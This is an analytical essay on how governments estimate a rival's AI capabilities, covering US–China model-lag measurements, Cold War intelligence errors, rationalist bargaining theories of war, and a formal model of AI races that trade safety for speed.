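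Estimates of national totals are much less reliable. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Capacity is hard to count partly because several of the largest data-centre landlords have never listed on a stock exchange and most of the documents are in Chinese. The paper's own count of more than 1,000 facilities gives China over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, but analysts can't tell from a building's capacity how much of it is used for AI.

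Chips are also hard to assign to a country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But Chinese companies rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Others smuggle chips in. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia.

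An analyst who counted only legal chip shipments to China would underestimate what Chinese developers can use today, because they also rent computing power from foreign owners. But including all of that rented power might lead the analyst to overestimate what China would have in a war, when the owners could cut it off. Chinese factories could not quickly make up the loss. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

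Even an exact count of a rival's chips would only partly show how advanced its AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American agencies notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead in AI. China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service, but officials in Washington start planning sabotage. The article also describes the opposite error, in which the agencies miss a powerful new model architecture. Better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much as hardware, but satellites can't photograph them. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for foreign agencies to notice in time, especially if they have to watch many laboratories, each with several sites.

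States can learn about a rival's research from what its scientists publish or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin in a letter that the Allies were probably working on a bomb. But a halt in publication is easy to misread. If a Chinese company stopped publishing its models, it might have started working for the army, or it might only have decided to charge for them.

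For now, Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and American officials can download and test them. The leading American companies don't publish their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. AI Frontiers still argues that China can judge its rival's AI more easily, because American laboratories have been lax about security and the Chinese state can watch its own people much more closely. If Chinese spies copied an American model's weights, China's data centres would look the same from above and its published models would seem as far behind as before.

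A company can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. If he is right, Moonshot's scores partly reflect American work and may overstate how well the company would do without access to it.

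### How far behind is China?

Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about eight, and they all compare models that companies have released.

Raschka measures the lag by counting back from the day a company published a model's weights to the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched that model's score on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag had grown to 93 days by December 3 only because no better open-weight model had appeared. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on October 23, 12 days before it published the weights. Counting from that date, the lag was 52 days.

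Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch researcher Alexander Barry put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. He published this in October, when the best open-weight model on his index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so he and Raschka measured different models as well as different skills.

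The US Commerce Department tests Chinese models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months.

CAISI uses a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then finds when an American model first matched the Chinese model's ability. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. If DeepSeek's model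 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall and one from February on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that this gap had broadly held. AISI had compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack.

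| Who measured | Model | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 by December 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
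| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 4–5 months |

Estimates disagree largely because developers can see the questions on some tests in advance but not on others. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or its questions can leak into the training data. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this explanation. On three public sets of mathematics problems, the model came within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%.

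The private tests deserve more weight for this reason, and half a year seems a safer guess for the lag than two or three months. But the lag also varies by skill. GLM-5.2 was further behind overall than on cyber tasks, while the reverse seems true of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The quality of the tests is also uncertain. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed and could not get enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

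None of these figures measures military strength. The test closest to war is probably a cyber range called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete 32 steps to break into a small corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. But the test gave models advantages they would not have against an enemy's air-defence network. The corporate network had no defenders, the testers did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and they had deliberately left a way through.

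Foreign observers also learn little from a benchmark score about how an army trains with a model and uses it. Chinese commanders who had trained for a year with a model six months behind the frontier might get more out of it than American commanders would get from a better model that their lawyers and procurement officers had not yet approved.

### The Soviet bomb and the missile gap

Governments have a long and poor record of estimating one another's secret technology. In July 1948 the director of the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union could conceivably have an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was most likely. The agency repeated this forecast a year later. The Soviets tested their first bomb on August 29, 1949. On September 3 an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test, but CIA analysts evidently had not heard, and on September 20 they circulated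 another paper giving 1953 as the most probable date.

Analysts sensibly based their estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb on the time the Americans had needed, then added time for weak Soviet industry and an apparent shortage of uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought uranium so scarce in the Soviet Union that he expected the bomb to take up to 20 years. But Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the Soviets got uranium from occupied Germany and Eastern Europe. An analyst who concludes today that China cannot have a given model because it lacks the chips to train one could make similar mistakes, by overlooking that China might have stolen the model's weights or rented computers to train it.

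American analysts then made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviet missile force. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the following year a national intelligence estimate projected that it could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". In September 1961, after seeing photographs from the first spy satellites, the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably about four.

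Before satellite photographs arrived, American analysts mostly estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged high estimates by boasting that his country turned out rockets like sausages. The American armed services also had money at stake. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates and in September 1961 still put the number of Soviet launchers at about 50. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave much lower estimates. Satellites largely settled the matter because launch sites for those early missiles were huge and easy to recognise, but a photograph of a data centre would not settle a similar dispute about AI.

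### The KGB's computer model

The KGB used a computer model to measure the overall balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States. A 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board on the Soviet war scare of the early 1980s, declassified in 2015, describes the model. It combined some 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data and scored Soviet strength against an American strength fixed at 100. Soviet officials thought their country would be safe at 60 and have a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the model gave it only 45. At 40 they would have considered it dangerously inferior, and they feared that American leaders might then be tempted to launch a surprise nuclear attack.

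The figure of 45 may have been a reasonable estimate of relative strength, since the Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one and falling further behind. The mistake was to infer from it how likely the Americans were to attack. The Soviet Union had more nuclear warheads than the United States at the time and could still retaliate after a first strike, so its economic weakness did little to make such a strike attractive. Meanwhile, KGB officers abroad were looking for signs of an attack, such as lights on late in government offices. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, some of them sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

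An index of AI capability could mislead a government in much the same way. A country might fall from 90% to 70% of its rival's score without losing any ability to retaliate, but a leader who saw that figure fall every month might conclude that time was running out.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned step by step through hard problems. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. According to a Cipher Brief article quoted in AI Frontiers, senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said they were surprised.

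They could have seen it coming without spies. DeepSeek had published an earlier model, V3, in December, and SemiAnalysis calculates that it scored 94.1 on a composite of benchmarks, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some people then overcorrected by comparing the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of V3's training run with the entire budgets of American laboratories, although DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments. By Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it was released. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around then and has since grown.

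By the autumn, American officials sounded confident again. CAISI had tested DeepSeek's models and found them behind American ones in performance, cost and security. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind".

In July 2026, American leaders had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models at designing the visible parts of websites and apps. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, American and British testers reported that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. In 41 attempts, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the strongest American models did so in an average of 20 of 41. The headline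 and the tests were about different skills, so a minister who had seen only one of them would have got the wrong idea of how K3 compared with American models.

### What advisers asked for in the Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which players recommended a course of action to the president. They received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for support.

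The players had to judge whether to believe the technical claims behind both pieces of news. China might have been planning to spend the money without any real prospect of finishing in a year, and the American company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The players wanted the government to get better at tracking frontier AI at home and abroad, and at quickly working out whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Many recommended investment and looser energy rules for American companies, and some suggested giving the companies access to classified data.

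The players' recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed about AGI. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage favoured an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Real officials, with more at stake, might behave differently. Still, the exercise suggests that better intelligence about Chinese progress would not by itself produce agreement, because the players also disagreed about what an AGI programme would threaten.

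### Why leaders lean one way or the other

Leaders tend to underestimate a rival when they assume that it must follow their own country's path. Groves made this mistake about uranium, and people made it about DeepSeek when they thought only the largest American budgets could produce a good reasoning model. Pride makes it worse, since a government that believes its rival's political system stifles invention will be slow to notice the rival's inventions. Officials who designed chip export controls also have a reason to welcome evidence that the controls are working. A rival, in turn, has a reason to look weak. AI Frontiers warns that China might spread false information to hide its progress and avoid sabotage.

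Other pressures raise estimates. Intelligence officers usually suffer more for missing a threat than for exaggerating one, and armed services can use a strong enemy to justify their budgets. Companies have similar interests. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, on the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A developer that wants cheap electricity and light regulation benefits if politicians think China is close behind, though it may tell investors that its lead is secure.

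Chinese developers also have reasons to boast. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. CAISI has a stake in the results too, since it belongs to the department whose secretary announced that American AI dominates. But it committed to a set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its estimate of an eight-month gap agrees with what *How far behind are open models?* found on private benchmarks. Its numbers look more trustworthy than the secretary's summary of them.

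A government that overestimates its rival's AI may be frightened into cutting corners on safety, and one that underestimates it may demand more than the rival will concede. Which error is more likely depends partly on where the rival keeps its best work. American officials can learn a lot about China's commercial laboratories by testing the models they publish, but might overlook a secret military project entirely. Chinese officials who tested only the models on sale would underestimate the United States whenever its companies kept stronger ones for internal use, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

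## How underestimating a rival can lead to war

A government that underestimates its rival's AI will probably demand more than the rival is willing to give. The two may still avoid war, because they can keep negotiating after the rival refuses. Whether they fight depends partly on how much their estimates of the rival's AI differ and partly on how much damage each expects to suffer in a war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how these two factors are related.

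### When a peaceful settlement exists

Fearon starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. He imagines two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is then worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each feels certain of winning, each expects a fight to be worth $80 and won't accept less, so no split of the $100 satisfies both.

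The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory, and let *x* be the share that goes to A, from 0 to 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A puts its chance of winning at pA, while B puts A's chance at pB. Fighting causes losses of cA to A and cB to B, each measured as a fraction of what the territory is worth to that state.

A expects to get pA − cA from fighting, so it accepts any settlement that gives it at least that much. B expects to get 1 − pB − cB, so it accepts any settlement that gives A no more than pB + cB. A settlement that suits both exists only when

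pA − cA ≤ pB + cB, which is the same as pA − pB ≤ cA + cB.

The two sides can still find a settlement they both prefer to war if their estimates of A's chances differ by no more than the combined costs of war. The settlements between the two limits make up the bargaining range. The result assumes that neither leader enjoys gambling and that the two sides can divide what they are quarrelling over. Fearon thinks they nearly always can, because states can trade one issue for another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France.

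Suppose A and B dispute a territory. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war over it, B thinks A's chance is 40%, and war would do each side damage worth 10% of the territory. A then wants at least 60% of the territory and B will give up at most 50%, so no settlement suits both. Their estimates of their own chances, 70% for A and 60% for B, add up to more than 100%, a condition called mutual optimism. If war would instead do each side damage worth 40% of the territory, A would accept as little as 30% and B would give up as much as 80%. Any share for A in that range would suit both, even though they disagree about their strength as much as before.

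A mistake by just one of the two states can rule out a settlement. In the first example, if A's true chance is 0.4, B has judged correctly, and A's underestimate of B is enough to prevent a deal. If A had made the opposite mistake and put its chance at 0.2, it would have accepted as little as 0.1. In this model, overestimating a rival leads a state to concede too much, while underestimating one can lead it into a war. Outside the model, overestimating a rival can also be dangerous, because it can prompt a preventive attack.

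### How large a mistake has to be

The costs of war determine how large a mistake two states can survive. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how differently the same model treats different kinds of conflict:

| Conflict | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Cost to A, cost to B | Least A accepts | Most B gives up | Settlement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
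| Cheap war | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |
| Costly war | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Cyber conflict | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.49 | No |
| A expects to disarm B | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.80 | No |

In a nuclear war that destroyed both countries' cities, each country would lose more than almost any prize could be worth. Measured as a share of the prize's value, their combined losses would then be greater than 1. Two estimates of a probability can't differ by more than 1, so no mistake about the chance of winning, however large, could rule out a settlement.

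The protection is weaker if A also misjudges how much damage it would suffer in a war. In the last row of the table, A believes that its AI can find nearly all of B's missiles. This belief raises A's estimate of its chance of winning and lowers the damage it expects to suffer, because few missiles would be left to hit its cities. B still thinks it could retaliate. Believing in a disarming strike therefore raises the risk of war more than believing in a better tank, even if the strike would fail.

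Fearon also measures costs relative to the stakes. A war over an uninhabited island is costly even if few people die, because the winner gets so little. A leader who thinks that losing the AI race means losing her country's independence may accept costs she would never accept over an island. Exaggerated claims about superintelligence can therefore weaken nuclear deterrence, as missile defence can.

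Cyberattacks usually cost the attacker much less than missile attacks, and the victim may not know whom to punish. In the table's cyber conflict, the two sides' estimates differ by only six percentage points, but that is enough to lead to conflict. No intelligence agency could estimate a rival's hacking ability that precisely.

The model fits cyberattacks imperfectly. They rarely give the winner everything in dispute. The victim may also lose much more than the attacker, in which case it could in principle pay the attacker to stop, but an attacker who wants to deny responsibility can't openly ask for payment. A small misjudgement is more likely to start a cyber operation than a war, and the greater danger is that the attacker also misjudges how the victim will respond.

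### Why governments cannot simply compare notes

Two governments that disagree about their strength could apparently resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate of each side's strength, and would then see that some settlement was better than war. So a theory of war between rational states has to explain why they don't share their information.

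He answers that each side also wants the best terms it can get. If a warning alone could win concessions, a weak state would issue the same warning as a strong one, and the other side would learn nothing from it. On July 21, 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. He meant it, but the warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

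A government can make its warning more believable by doing something that a weaker or less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but such actions can also make war more likely. States also bluff by exaggerating their military strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of the Soviet Union, which reportedly had planes loop round out of sight and fly over a military parade again so that foreign observers would overcount them.

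Some states hide their strength. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. Most historians who have studied the war closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had, but the tsar and his advisers refused because they thought Japan would not dare to fight.

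Japan could hardly have corrected the Russians. They would have had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Japan attacked that February and won the war.

Some military advantages work only while they are secret. *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, calls them "clandestine capabilities". Revealing one may let the enemy find a countermeasure, but an enemy that doesn't know about it may start a fight it would otherwise have avoided. The paper's main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines in the Cold War, which would have become less useful once the Soviet navy understood how it worked.

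Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry reveal such secrets more often than scholars had assumed. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace that capability or doubts that the enemy could counter it. It may also show what a weapon can do without showing how. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this middle course. In Holmes's example, a navy convinces its rivals that its anti-ship missile can hit ships from a certain distance, but keeps the technical details of the missile and its sensors secret. The American strategist Thomas Mahnken similarly argues for revealing weapons deliberately in *Selective Disclosure*, where his examples include the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft.

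Holmes adds that appearances can mislead even specialists. Soviet warships of the late Cold War carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck and looked formidable. American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull, which was better technology but made the ships look unimpressive. A navy that looks stronger than its rival might therefore still lose to it in battle.

### What a state would hide about its AI

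Finding ways into a rival's networks is the military use of AI that a state has the most reason to keep secret. An attack may depend on a single flaw in the rival's software, which the rival can often fix within days of learning about it. China can parade a missile through Beijing without making it less dangerous, but if Chinese officials proved to the Americans that they could switch off a US command network, they would also be telling them where to look for the flaw.

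Each government therefore knows more about its own successes than about its rival's. The hidden break-ins that Rendall and colleagues warn about could make both sides too optimistic, even if every report their leaders received was true. Each would count on the damage it could do without knowing about the damage it would suffer.

Green and Long's argument also suggests an exception. A government with only one way into an enemy network will guard it closely, but a government whose AI finds new flaws every week could reveal some and still have others to use. Its demonstrations would also be more convincing, because a weaker rival could not keep them up. As AI gets better at finding flaws, the strongest states may lose less by showing what they can do, while weaker states still have to hide what little they have.

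A state loses less by revealing that it has a powerful general model than by revealing a secret that a rival can counter with a software patch. Even after learning of the model, the rival would still face better engineers and planners. But the news may prompt the rival to spend more on its own AI or try to steal the model.

A company can also demonstrate some of a model's abilities without releasing it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, gave foreign governments good evidence that its unreleased model was strong at mathematics. A weaker laboratory could not have faked the proof, and others could check it without seeing the model's weights.

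Even a state's own generals may be unsure how strong some of its AI is. Holmes points out that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. A military AI system that only a few people know about has the same problem. Its owner may overrate it because nobody has tried to break it, while a rival that doesn't know it exists may underestimate the owner's strength.

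Rivals can disagree even without secrets. Fearon notes that military analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions about what a new technology will do, though he treats this as a limit on rationality. The players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise disagreed in this way.

### Can both sides rationally expect to win?

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". He thought the disagreement came mostly from moods and national pride. Fearon replied that private information could lead even rational states to disagree, and that war could break out without any disagreement about strength. For example, a state may know exactly how strong its rival is but misjudge how much the rival cares about the dispute.

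In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that mutual optimism cannot make fully rational states fight. They explain why with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both then agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Alice would like to play if she has rolled a four, five or six, because Bob's die is equally likely to show any number.

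But Alice should also ask when Bob would agree to play. If he agrees only with a four or better, her four can only tie or lose, so she should play only with a five or a six. Bob reasons the same way about her, so a five can now only tie or lose, and both should play only with a six. Two sixes would tie and leave both players paying the fee, so neither ever agrees to play, whatever they roll.

War differs from dice in many ways, but it is still sensible for a government that is confident because of its secret AI to ask why its rival is also willing to fight. The rival may have a secret of its own. Fey and Ramsay prove the result for any situation in which war is wasteful, war happens only if both sides choose to stand firm, and either side can opt for a settlement instead. They extend it to some leaders who handle information badly.

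Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), object to the assumption that either side can always choose a settlement. Under that assumption, a state that likes the current arrangement could keep its rival negotiating forever, even if the rival would rather fight than accept the terms. In reality, the rival can break off talks and attack.

In one bargaining model, a state makes a final offer of territory to a rival that may be weak or strong. Suppose a weak rival has a 50% chance of winning a war and a strong one has an 80% chance, perhaps because it has a secret military AI system. Fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10% of the territory. A weak rival would therefore accept 40% of the territory, but a strong one would want 70%. The state can offer 70% and be certain of peace, or offer 40% and risk war if the rival is strong.

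If it thinks weak and strong are equally likely, it gets 0.3 from the generous offer. The low offer gives it 0.6 if the rival is weak and 0.1, after the costs of war, if the rival is strong. That averages 0.35, so a perfectly rational government makes the low offer and accepts a 50% risk of war. It will keep doing so as long as it puts the chance of a strong rival below

(ph − pw) / (ph − pw + cD + cS),

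where ph and pw are the strong and weak rivals' chances of winning, and cD and cS are the two sides' costs. Here the threshold is 60%. If the costs rise to 0.4 each, it falls to about 27%. More expensive wars make governments more careful, but a government that is fairly sure its rival has no secret system may still take the gamble.

Fey and Ramsay could reply that the rival's refusal reveals that it is strong, so the first government should quickly improve its offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this works only if the rival must be one of two types. If it could also be a third, moderately strong type, the government may conclude after a refusal that it faces the moderate one and make a second offer that is still too low. Crises also have deadlines, and the rival may attack before a better offer arrives.

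Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, later studied crises in which either side can start a war alone. One of their examples concerns a new and untested weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each country is equally likely to be able to attack with the weapon, only defend against it, or do neither. A country that can attack with the weapon wins 90% of the time against a country that can do neither, but only 30% of the time against one that can only defend. In all other pairings, the chances are even.

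Before considering what its rival will do, a country with the weapon estimates its chance of victory at about 57%, and so does a country with the defence. If the losses from war are small enough, both prefer war to an equal division. Yet only the country with the weapon attacks. A country's decision to start a war matters only if its rival isn't already attacking, and a rival that holds back probably doesn't have the weapon. The defence is useless against a rival without the weapon, so the country with the defence would suffer the losses of war for only an even chance of winning. The country with the weapon still has a 60% chance of winning, on average, against rivals that hold back.

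In this example, two confident countries with good defences therefore stay at peace, while a country with the weapon attacks one that has neither the weapon nor good defences and expects to lose. The reason for a government's confidence matters as much as how confident it is. A state that trusts its AI to repair its own networks has less reason to start a war than one that trusts its AI to break into other states' networks.

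*Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020) suggests another reason why a rival's willingness to fight may not restrain an optimistic government. States sometimes fight because they care intensely about the outcome, even when they expect to lose. When Russia ordered general mobilisation in 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Russian officials lacked confidence in victory but were determined to fight. The Germans could not infer from the mobilisation that Russia had secret grounds for optimism, so they had no strong reason to lower their own hopes.

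The same could easily happen over Taiwan. If China seemed ready to fight despite apparently having worse AI, American officials might attribute this to nationalism and overlook the possibility that Chinese AI was better than they thought. Fey and Ramsay are right that a rival's refusal to back down is evidence of its strength. But it is weak evidence when the rival has other reasons to fight, and it helps only if the government facing that rival notices it.

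### Overconfidence in a wargame

Real leaders are not fully rational, and psychologists have found that most people exaggerate their own abilities and their control over events. In 2006, Dominic Johnson of Princeton University and his colleagues tested whether this overconfidence makes people more warlike. They recruited 200 volunteers to lead fictional countries in a computer wargame, according to a New Scientist article that Daily Kos reposted as *Overconfidence is a disadvantage in war, finds study*. The players predicted their rank among the 200, with 1 as the best.

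Players who launched unprovoked attacks had predicted on average that they would finish 60th, while those who avoided war had predicted 75th. Accurate predictions across all players would have averaged about 100th, so both groups were overconfident, the attackers more so. Players who expected to do best tended to do worst, and men were on average more overconfident than women.

Players who predict their own rank are also estimating everyone else, so a player who expects to come 60th out of 200 is probably underestimating many of the others. The experiment fits Blainey's view that hopes of victory need not come from secret knowledge. It does not show how often presidents make the same mistake, because they have advisers and intelligence agencies and risk much more than a volunteer in a game. However, *Fortune Favours the Bold* notes that groups and states may make individual biases worse.

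*Fortune Favours the Bold* also complicates the finding that overconfidence leads to failure. In its computer simulation of competing states, overconfidence can bring advantages. If bold leaders sometimes make gains that cautious leaders never attempt, experience will not reliably teach them caution. A leader who has gained from several risky confrontations may enter the next one even surer of winning, which could be a serious mistake against a rival with better AI.

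### When AI progress speeds up

Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's ideas to a period in which AI automates scientific research and so speeds up military technology. It distinguishes two dangers. The first is that no peaceful arrangement may be in everyone's interest to maintain, for example because one state is about to become far stronger and can't commit itself to using that strength with restraint. The second is that such an arrangement exists but leaders fail to reach it. Underestimating a rival mainly contributes to the second danger, since a government may hold out for terms it wrongly thinks it could win by force.

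He expects faster progress to increase both the amount of private information and its value. Suppose a spy's report on a rival's AI is six months old. Its estimate of the rival's capability will be too low by a factor of about 1.4 if that capability doubles every year, and by a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. An intelligence agency could therefore work as well as before and still give its government a much less accurate picture of the rival's AI.

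Cotton-Barratt also argues that a state that has just gained an advantage may be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale, because the rival would learn from the demonstration and respond. In the past, governments sometimes learned who was stronger from a small war or an incident at sea before they risked anything larger. A state that must use its new weapon all at once or not at all can't show its strength in a limited clash like these. The rival may then refuse a reasonable offer because it doesn't know how strong the state is.

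Fast change could also make leaders reason badly. They would have no similar period to learn from, and some of the technologies that mattered most might still be a few months away. They would be under great stress, and frightened populations might turn to national pride, which would make it harder to accept limits on sovereignty, even in exchange for peace.

His first remedy is to study the strategic situation and make sure leaders on all sides understand it. He also wants governments to reach an early agreement on how to share the power that AI brings. Sharing only the wealth might not be enough, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. He hopes AI systems could one day inspect a rival's forces or help the two sides negotiate without exposing their secrets. But he expects the danger to grow before anyone trusts such systems enough.

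On his account, spying has mixed effects. Learning how capable a rival's AI is reduces the disagreement that leads to war, but stealing the model changes the balance of power. Better computer security prevents both, so a laboratory that keeps out foreign spies may also leave the spies' government knowing less about how strong its rival has become.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* generally favours letting rivals know more about each other's AI, but warns that openness can also backfire, because what a government learns might alarm it. In Fearon's model, full disclosure would always help two states that disagreed only about who would win a war today. Disclosure would help less if it showed one state that it was falling behind and would soon be unable to resist the other. It might therefore help most while the two sides are still close and neither has discovered something it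 would badly want to hide.

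## How beliefs about a rival change the speed and safety of the race

A government's beliefs about its rival's AI also affect how carefully it builds its own. Testing an AI system takes time that a developer could spend on the next one, so a country that thinks its rival is close behind may skip some tests. Several formal models describe this choice, and their results differ on whether knowing more about a rival makes the race safer.

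### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

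A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ, which would give it a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore accepts defeat only when

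*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

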